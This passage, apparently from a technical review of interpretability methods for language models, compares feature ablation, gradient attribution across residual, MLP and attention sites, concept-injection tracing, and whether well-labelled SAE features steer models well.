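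The task features mattered as a group, though. Removing nine TopK features together lowered accuracy on word classification from 100% to 18.4%, while removing similarly active sets of other features left it at 93.6% on average. Features can therefore be necessary for a task without having a stable effect on the output. This makes sense for copying, because a feature that helps the model copy "apple" in one text and "car" in another should affect different words in each.

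Removing a good French feature might make "chat" less likely in one sentence and "pain" less likely in another, so the cosine between the two effects would be near zero. But the total probability of French words would fall in both sentences. An inconsistent effect on individual words therefore counts against a label only if the label predicts the same words every time.

Hoang and colleagues tested only one site, so their results don't show whether MLP or attention features have more consistent effects. Their method would suit that comparison, since scaling every effect to length 1 removes the most obvious influence of dose. Researchers would still need to match doses across sites, because a large change can make later layers respond in a different way.

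### Attribution across three sites

Running the model again for every feature takes a lot of computation, so researchers often estimate effects from gradients, which describe how the output responds to a small change in each activation. Marks and colleagues built their sparse feature circuits from features with causal effects, using dictionaries at all three sites in every layer. They also introduced SHIFT, a method in which a person examines the features that influence a classifier and removes those irrelevant to its task. For example, if a classifier of professions relied on gender, the person would remove features such as "female person".

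Marks and colleagues report that SHIFT improved the classifier's generalisation. This is useful evidence that the labels reflect what the features do, because the person chose which features to remove by their meaning. But the improvement came from removing the whole set of features, so it doesn't show which site had the better measures.

Adding up effects from several sites can count the same influence twice. In the French example, suppose each unit of u raises an output score by 1. The stream feature is credited with 5 and the MLP feature with 1, for a total of 6. But the French in the stream raises the score by only 5, because the stream's 5 units already include the MLP's 1.

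According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, contributions add up correctly over a "complete cut", a set of variables that all influence must pass through and in which no variable depends on another. All the residual-stream features at one layer, together with the reconstruction errors, form such a cut if they cover every token position. Adding the same layer's MLP features would mean the set is no longer a complete cut.

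The researchers used Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries to trace how an injected concept affects the model's answer. They calculated each feature's contribution by multiplying how much its activation changed with injection strength by how much the output changed with that activation. When the concept was "bread", the graph began with food-related and more general features in the residual stream. It led through features in later layers to a transcoder feature in layer 45, labelled as active on tokens before an emphatic "no".

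Ablation supported the result for layer 45, where replacing the MLP's output with its average from runs without an injection reduced detection from 39.0% to 24.2%. Attribution also assigned large contributions to the attention outputs of layers 39 and 61 for several concepts, but replacing whole attention outputs in the same way hardly changed detection. Other components may have compensated, or the contributions may have mattered for too few concepts to change the average detection rate. Until someone tests these explanations, a large attribution at an attention site is weak evidence that the features there are necessary.

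The study used residual stream features to describe what the researchers had injected, and transcoder features to describe steps towards the answer. It did not compare features for the same concept across sites, so it provides no evidence of convergent validity.

### Good labels and good steering

If features with clear labels also steered the model well, researchers could use label scores to choose a site for interventions. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, tested whether such features do steer well, using 90 SAEs of five types and six levels of sparsity, trained on the middle layers of three models. They scored interpretability by the accuracy of the features' automatic labels. To steer the model, they added a feature's direction to the residual stream while the model answered a request. A judge then rated the answer from 0 to 2 for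 how well it expressed the concept, followed the request and read fluently.

The two scores had a Kendall rank correlation of 0.298 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.42). If there were no ties, the dictionary with better labels also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. The correlation was 0.54 among dictionaries with about 50 active features per token, but slightly negative among those with about 520 or 820.

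They then chose the features that most changed the model's confidence in its next token when amplified. This improved steering by 52.5% over the best earlier output-based selection method, but the correlation between steering and interpretability fell to about zero. A dictionary's average label score therefore doesn't predict how well its most influential features will steer the model. Because both scores described whole dictionaries, the result doesn't show that a clear label makes an individual feature worse for steering.

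Labels describe when the encoder activates a feature, while steering uses only the decoder direction, so the weak relationship is less surprising. Paulo and colleagues found that transcoder features have better labels than SAE features, but this doesn't mean they would be better for changing the model's behaviour. All 90 dictionaries were trained on the residual stream, so it is also unknown whether label scores predict steering any better at the MLP or attention output.
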